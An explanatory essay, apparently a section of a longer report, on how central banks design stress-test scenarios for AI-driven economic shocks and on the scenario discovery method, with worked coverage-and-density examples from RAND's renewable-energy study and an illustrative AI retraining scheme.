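National house prices had not fallen in dollar terms in either of the earlier episodes, so an analyst working in 2005 would probably have judged a 30 percent fall to be well outside the plausible range, even after carefully allowing for correlation. The Fed concluded that a scenario can be plausible even if it has never occurred. Its rule for house prices now requires a fall of at least 25 percent relative to income, or a fall to the lowest level reached after the financial crisis, whichever is larger. The 25 percent is the average of the three episodes. Two of them were falls of around 16 or 17 percent, so most of the average comes from the financial crisis, which nobody would have predicted from the earlier data.

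### AI shocks without a history

An analyst testing banks against AI has less precedent to draw on than an analyst in 2005, who had at least two housing recessions to study.

Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (March 2026) reported that the Bank planned to model the economic and financial effects of a full-blown AI shock, amid fears of large job losses. The Bank would also consider adding the results to its bank stress tests, to capture a wave of defaults by households and companies. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, and had called for stress tests specific to AI.

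Sarah Breeden (2026), the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote on 1 April that the Bank was already using scenario analysis to study the "range and distribution" of plausible outcomes for the economy and financial markets, and would use it to make sure that its wider stress tests covered enough of those outcomes. The word "distribution" implies some view of which outcomes are more likely, which the Fed avoids giving for its recession.

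Breeden also said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption. She said it was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when they would "herd", meaning that many would sell at the same time and deepen a crash.

Simulations of this sort are one way around the lack of past crashes caused by AI agents, because researchers can put agents in an artificial market and watch what they do. But the results are specific to the agents they choose. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, and might now be growing even faster. She said that the Bank had been surprised that spring and should prepare for more surprises. Supervisors may therefore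 learn little about next year's market from a simulation with this year's agents.

### The AI element in the private-markets exercise

The Bank of England's most detailed example of AI in a scenario comes from an exercise mainly about how private markets would cope with a global recession. Private markets are the business of lending to companies, or buying them, outside the public stock and bond markets. The *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), published in June, begins with a geopolitical crisis that breaks up supply chains, especially for computer hardware, and pushes up energy prices. British GDP falls by 4 percent, unemployment reaches 7.5 percent, and inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7 percent.

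AI affects the scenario in two ways. Investors mark down software and service companies because they expect AI to compete with them. Expensive energy and scarce hardware also make AI more expensive to use and delay new models, so the expected productivity gains arrive late and the recovery is slower than after past crises. GDP grows by only 0.7 percent a year in years three to five, which leaves it about 2 percent below where it started.

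These two effects fit together awkwardly. If AI gets more expensive and improves more slowly, it threatens software companies less, at least for a while, so one might expect their shares to hold up better. Both effects could still occur together if investors worried about the longer run, and the Bank may have wanted both sources of stress in one scenario.

The AI element also makes little difference to the numbers. British technology companies lose 20 percent of their revenue and half of their share value by the second year, but so do industrial, property and financial companies, though technology takes longer to recover than industry and property. The Bank describes the whole scenario as severe but plausible and checks it against the 2008 crisis, the shocks of the 2020s and its own earlier stress tests. These comparisons are a reasonable check on a 4 percent fall in GDP, but they can't show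 whether the AI part is realistic, because none of those episodes contained anything like it.

The exercise has two rounds, a design that would suit AI well. The 46 participants, who include banks, insurers and pension funds, first report how they would react to the scenario. The Bank of England then tells them in aggregate what the others would do, and they can change their answers. This can expose a rush to exit that no single firm would have predicted from its own plans. The exercise is voluntary, and the Bank says it is not testing whether any one institution would survive. The final report is due in 2027.

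### What the Bank has announced since

By the summer, the Bank's concerns extended beyond lost jobs. Taaffe-Maguire (2026), in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, writes that the Bank's July stability report listed a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the complicated debts of AI companies. The Bank's financial policy committee was also unsure how large the productivity gains would be and when they would come.

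In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that turmoil caused by AI was one of the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. According to people familiar with the matter, the Bank had not made a decision.

The Bank made a firmer commitment in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank's 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario based on frontier AI, the most capable models. The test will examine how firms would respond to an attack or breakdown and restore their services. In research by the Bank and Britain's financial conduct regulator, 88 percent of the firms that responded expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their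 risks within two years. The Bank also scheduled a December exercise in which the authorities would practise dealing with several AI-related incidents at once.

In the same report, the Bank warned about the financing of the AI boom. It estimated that the large technology companies that run data centres would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) adds that the committee was worried about trouble in energy, government debt and AI financing occurring at the same time. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a further warning that AI agents reacting to the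 same information could make markets more volatile.

It makes sense that the Bank of England's firmest plan is for cyberattacks. To test a bank's defences, the Bank of England only has to describe an outage that a well-run bank ought to be able to handle, such as several days without payments, and see whether the bank handles it. It can base the size of the shock on what the public needs from banks, without knowing how likely an attack is or what AI will do to GDP. A shock to jobs and output is harder to size because that requires some view about what AI will do.

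### Two different kinds of high unemployment

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is one such view, and its unemployment rate looks at first like something out of a stress test.

| | Fed, 2026 test | Bank of England, private markets | Anthropic Institute, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Investors lose their appetite for risk | Geopolitical crisis and broken supply chains | AI takes over much of office work |
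| Peak unemployment, or level at the end | 10% (US) | 7.5% (UK) | 11.9% (US) |
| Output | Falls for six quarters | Falls by 4% | 32% above the no-AI path |
| When unemployment gets there | After seven quarters | Years three to five | After three and a half years |

In the extreme scenario, the economy in January 2030 is about 42 percent larger than in mid-2026, including the ordinary 2 percent growth of the no-AI path. Unemployment is higher than in the Fed's recession scenario, but there is no recession. By the Mahalanobis distance, this would be extremely implausible, like the boom with mass layoffs in the two-variable example. The distance is large because unemployment has nearly always risen when firms could not sell their output. If AI makes firms lay people off because they can produce more without them, that correlation no longer applies. The distance cannot be used to distinguish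 a nonsensical scenario from one that breaks the historical pattern because it has a new cause. That requires an argument about the mechanism, which is plausible here, although its speed is very much in dispute.

The Fed's method could not produce this scenario. It starts with unemployment, and its model then works out a consistent path for GDP, which falls when unemployment rises by 5.5 points. The 2019 rules allow the Fed to adjust a few variables for "salient risks", and it has done so for a crisis in the euro area and a hard landing in China. An AI boom would need a much larger departure, because GDP would have to rise with unemployment, reversing the most basic relationship in the scenario. In its 2026 reply to comments, the Fed said that its current approach gives less emphasis to such risks, in exchange for scenarios that change less from year to year.

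The difference matters for a bank because it changes which borrowers get into trouble. An ordinary deep recession hurts nearly all of them, including shops, builders, landlords and factory workers. In the extreme scenario, the unemployed are mostly office workers, and the pay of manual and service workers rises by a third. Losses would presumably concentrate in professionals' mortgages and credit cards, in office buildings, and in loans to companies that AI has undercut. Many other companies would be more profitable than ever, and if the government taxed those profits to support people who had lost their jobs, more households would keep up their payments. So 11.9 percent unemployment might cost banks less in total than the Fed's 10 percent, though it might cost some banks much more, depending on who their customers are.

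Interest rates could also differ. In the Fed's scenario, rates on safe government bonds fall, which raises the value of the bonds banks already own and cushions their losses. An economy growing at 15 percent a year, with very high demand for data centres, would probably have rising rates. Banks would then lose money on their bonds and their mortgages at the same time.

A second obstacle is the test's short horizon. The Fed counts a bank's results over nine quarters, so a test that started in mid-2026 would finish in the autumn of 2028, before most of the job losses in the extreme scenario. Since the Fed repeats the test, a later round would cover them, but banks would then have to raise capital when the losses were already close.

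The Fed's choice of unemployment as its main variable could also fail, much as Anthropic's unemployment thresholds for policy could. If office pay fell freely, some professionals would fall behind on their mortgages while keeping their jobs, and the unemployment rate that the test starts from would look normal.

The Fed could test banks against an AI scenario without using it to set capital requirements. A bank that had to raise billions because of a guess about 2030 would have a legitimate complaint, and pointing out that the scenario is possible would be a poor answer. The Fed can already use additional scenarios in years when it sees large, unrelated risks, and the Bank of England's private-markets exercise shows that a central bank can run one without attaching capital requirements to the result. An exploratory test of this kind needs less evidence behind it. The Fed could give banks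 a scenario in which unemployment rises by 8 percentage points while GDP booms, and find out which would be in trouble, long before economists agree on whether it is likely.

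## Choosing scenarios by finding where a policy fails

Analysts can start with a policy, search for the conditions in which it would fail, and use a short description of those conditions as the scenario. The Federal Reserve works in the opposite order, writing a recession first and then finding out which banks it would hurt. Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and Benjamin Bryant set out the policy-first method in 2010 and called it scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes these scenarios as groups of possible futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals.

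*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) addresses decisions under deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions would lead to. The usual approach is to agree on assumptions and then work out the best policy, which doesn't work if people never agree. Lempert proposes starting with a policy instead and then looking for the futures in which it would fail.

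Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, in which analysts test a policy in many futures, find where it fails, change it and test it again. They want a robust policy, one that does fairly well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

### A renewable energy target that might cost too much

Bryant and Lempert tested a proposal known as 25x25 to find the conditions under which it would become unacceptably expensive. The proposal would have required a quarter of the electricity and motor fuel sold to American consumers to come from renewable sources by 2025, according to *Improving Cost-Effectiveness and Mitigating Risks of Renewable Energy Requirements* (2008), a RAND dissertation.

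*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) describes how Bryant and Lempert varied nine inputs to an existing simulation model. Testing every combination of three values per input would have taken 19,683 runs. They instead ran 882, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of runs evenly over the range of every input.

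*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the 2010 article's analysis on the same data, with small numerical differences. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the 882 runs, or about 10 percent.

A computer program then looks for a simple region that contains most of these failures. It starts with a box that holds every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of each input's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats. The analyst picks one box from the resulting sequence. The tutorial ends with a region that restricts only three of the nine inputs:

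| Input | Range in the 882 runs | Range in the failure region |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap biomass (plant material for fuel and power) | 450 to 1,000 million tons | Below 756 million tons |
| "Backstop" price of further biomass | $90 to $200 a ton | Above $150 a ton |
| Cut in transport fuel use when the price rises 10% | 2% to 8% | Below about 4% |

The scenario describes a future in which cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative is expensive, and drivers hardly cut back when fuel costs more. Fuel use stays high, so a quarter of it is a large amount, and producers have to make much of that from the expensive material. The tutorial drops the cost of turning plants into fuel, one of the nine inputs, because it added so little to the description, though an expert writing scenarios by hand might well have made it a main theme.

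### Coverage and density

Two numbers measure how well a region describes the failures:

- Coverage = failures inside the region ÷ all failures
- Density = failures inside the region ÷ all runs inside the region

The policy fails in 68 of the 95 runs in the three-input region and in 89 runs overall. The region's coverage is therefore 68 ÷ 89, or 76 percent, and its density is 68 ÷ 95, or 72 percent. Outside the region, the policy fails in only 21 of 787 runs, or under 3 percent. *REDS* (2019), a paper on algorithms for scenario discovery, notes that coverage and density are the same measures as recall and precision in machine learning.

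An analyst can usually raise one measure only by lowering the other. The tutorial reports three of the possible regions:

| Inputs restricted | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

Every case in the first region is a failure, but the region misses half of all failures and takes six conditions to describe. Someone who wants a warning of every failure needs high coverage, while someone who will spend a lot of money on each warning needs high density. Analysts also look for a description with few inputs, because people have to remember it.

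The tutorial repeats the search on ten resamples of the data to check that the region is not an accident of the sample. The three inputs in the final region appeared in all ten searches, and five of the other six appeared in two or fewer.

### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages much of the West's water, used robust decision making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, where supply was falling short of demand. Lempert reports that the agency ran its river models across 24,000 futures, which differed in climate, water demand, and how politicians would respond to a crisis.

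The river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period were the best indicators of where the system would get into trouble. A RAND analysis then grouped the futures by how large a response they would require. Current management was enough in one group, managers had to adapt in two, and they might have to transform the whole system in the last. Engineers can measure both flows, so managers can watch for signs that the river is heading towards the last group.

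The analysis also mapped which strategy looks best for different probabilities of the mildest and the most severe scenarios. This partly resolves the dispute between Stephen Schneider, who wanted experts to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios, and the scenario builders who refused. Readers can supply their own probabilities and see whether their disagreement would change the decision.

### A retraining scheme in 81 futures

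The same steps work on a small AI example. It is an illustration, not a calculation that Korinek and colleagues published, although the input values come from the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030:

- affected task share: 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5
- diffusion: 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6
- automation share: 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9
- new tasks per automated task: 0.5, 0.25 or 0

Four inputs with three values each make 81 combinations, few enough to try them all. The outcome is the net loss of labour tasks, which Korinek and colleagues define as

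Net loss = affected task share × diffusion × automation share × (1 − new-task ratio)

Suppose a government retraining scheme can cope with a net loss of up to 10 percent of labour tasks, an invented figure. The loss is 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one, so the scheme fails only in the extreme scenario.

Across all 81 combinations, it fails in 18. Each cell of the table covers the nine combinations of automation share and new-task ratio:

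| Affected task share | Diffusion 0.2 | Diffusion 0.4 | Diffusion 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 of 9 fail | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 0.3 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The region with a task share of at least 0.3 and diffusion of at least 0.4 contains 17 of the 18 failures, so its coverage is 94 percent. The policy fails in 17 of the 36 combinations in the region, so the region's density is 47 percent. Adding a third condition, an automation share of at least 0.75, raises density to 63 percent but lowers coverage to 83 percent.

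The three named scenarios could not show how close the scheme comes to failing in the substantial scenario. That scenario lies inside the region, and although the scheme copes with it, one change can be enough to make the scheme fail. Raising only the task share to its extreme value brings the loss to 11.3 percent, and raising only diffusion brings it to 10.1 percent. Changing only the automation share brings the loss to 8.1 percent, and changing only the new-task ratio brings it to 9 percent, but changing both brings it to 10.8 percent. The Institute left this mixed case in a footnote. An official running the scheme should therefore watch how much work AI can do and how widely people use it.

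She should not conclude that the scheme has an 18 in 81, or 22 percent, chance of failing, because that fraction depends on which values are on the list. Adding a fourth diffusion value of 0.1 would lower it to 17 percent, and adding 0.8 instead would raise it to 32 percent, but neither would change the scheme's actual chance of failing.

She may not need an exact probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reserve training places would cost $2 billion and prevent $20 billion of losses if the scheme were overwhelmed. The places are worth buying if she thinks the chance of that is above 10 percent. Two advisers who put the chance at 20 and 60 percent could both recommend buying them, however much they disagree about AI.

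### The choices that remain

Scenario discovery still depends on several choices by the analyst, and the threshold for failure is the most obvious. The table keeps the same 81 combinations and the same region, and changes only how large a loss the scheme can handle:

| Loss the scheme can handle | Combinations that fail | Coverage of the region | Density of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 69% | 86% |
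| 10% | 18 | 94% | 47% |
| 15% | 6 | 100% | 17% |

At 5 percent the region leaves out nearly a third of the failures, and at 15 percent it mostly contains futures in which the scheme works. An analyst would draw a different region in each case and describe the danger differently.

The input ranges matter just as much, as RAND's work on the target of 25 percent renewable energy by 2025 illustrates. An earlier study ran 1,500 cases, and even the most extreme raised energy spending by no more than 6 percent, or about $75 billion, according to American City & County's *25 Percent Renewable Energy by 2025 Possible for USA*. But RAND's 2008 study found that meeting the target would significantly raise costs to consumers unless technology made dramatic progress, as FMLink's *RAND study says major tech progress needed for 25 percent renewable energy* (2008) reports.

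*Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) also shows a government projection that put the extra cost at $68 billion for motor fuel and $9 billion for electricity. That one projection was about as high as the worst of the 1,500 earlier cases. Running a model many times does not reveal expensive futures that its assumptions leave out.

The 81 combinations have the same weakness. None has a task share above 0.5, and none includes robots that take over physical work.

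Lempert notes that RAND's model of the renewable target covers only 2025 and ignores incentives to develop new technology. If the target had pushed companies to find cheaper biofuels, it would have failed less often than it did in the model runs.

The retraining example uses an even cruder model, a single multiplication. In Korinek and colleagues' full model, a net loss of 10 percent of labour tasks forces only about 4 percent of all workers to leave cognitive occupations, because the others take on more of the remaining cognitive work. The multiplication also omits the labour that AI frees by helping people work faster. Including it, with the gain per task from the substantial scenario, raises the number of failures from 18 to 21. The region then contains 20 of the 21, so it is less sensitive to this omission than the count is.

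The choice of algorithm also affects which failure regions an analyst finds. The EMA Workbench tutorial uses a second algorithm, which splits the runs into a tree of smaller groups. Its two best regions together hold 83 percent of the failures, with a density of 57 percent, and neither is defined by the amount of cheap biomass. A planner who saw only this result would have no reason to worry about biomass supply, which is one of the three conditions in the first version. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found neither kind of algorithm clearly better and suggest using several and combining their results. *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares the wider family of methods on accuracy, flexibility and ease of interpretation.

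Sometimes there is no simple region to find. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen applied the box-cutting program to 286 climate-economy model runs, which other researchers had sorted into the five storylines used for emissions scenarios. The program's region for one storyline contained nearly all of that storyline's runs, but its region for another contained only 13 of 28. In the renewable energy case, the tutorial found no acceptable second region for the 21 failures that the first region missed.

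### The defenders' reply

Supporters of scenario discovery answer that people who pick scenarios by hand have to make the same choices. Lempert writes that experts who choose scenarios alone bring biases and inconsistencies, fail to anticipate some futures, and may produce scenarios that have little to do with the decision. A threshold of 10 percent is easy to criticise because it is written down, and a critic who prefers 5 percent can rerun the analysis, which she couldn't do with a storyline that a committee found convincing.

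Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen defend scenario discovery's practice of running many combinations of uncertainties first and simplifying afterwards. Traditional scenario writers reduce a long list of uncertainties to two or three big trends before calculating anything, which loses surprising combinations. Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, find that most climate and energy studies with only a handful of scenarios capture just part of the uncertainty. Researchers can now run far more. For example, Frey, Cao and colleagues evaluated more than 11,000 scenarios for German electricity in *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*.

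Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, adds that robust decision making aims "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions", and describes an experiment that gives the general idea some support. Participants had to manage a fishery and chose from a large set of options, only 5 percent of which held up in the worst cases. Those shown scenarios chose robust strategies more often than those shown forecasts, and paid more attention to bad outcomes. But the experiment did not test whether scenarios found by computer work better than ones chosen by hand.

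The reply is convincing about hidden choices and missing combinations. It answers the objection about the model less well, because searching cannot find a failure that the model cannot produce. The method also needs a clear standard of failure. A water agency has one, since it knows how much water it has promised to deliver. The 10 percent in the retraining example has no such basis, and an official who wanted to use the method seriously would first have to find out how many displaced workers her scheme could train.
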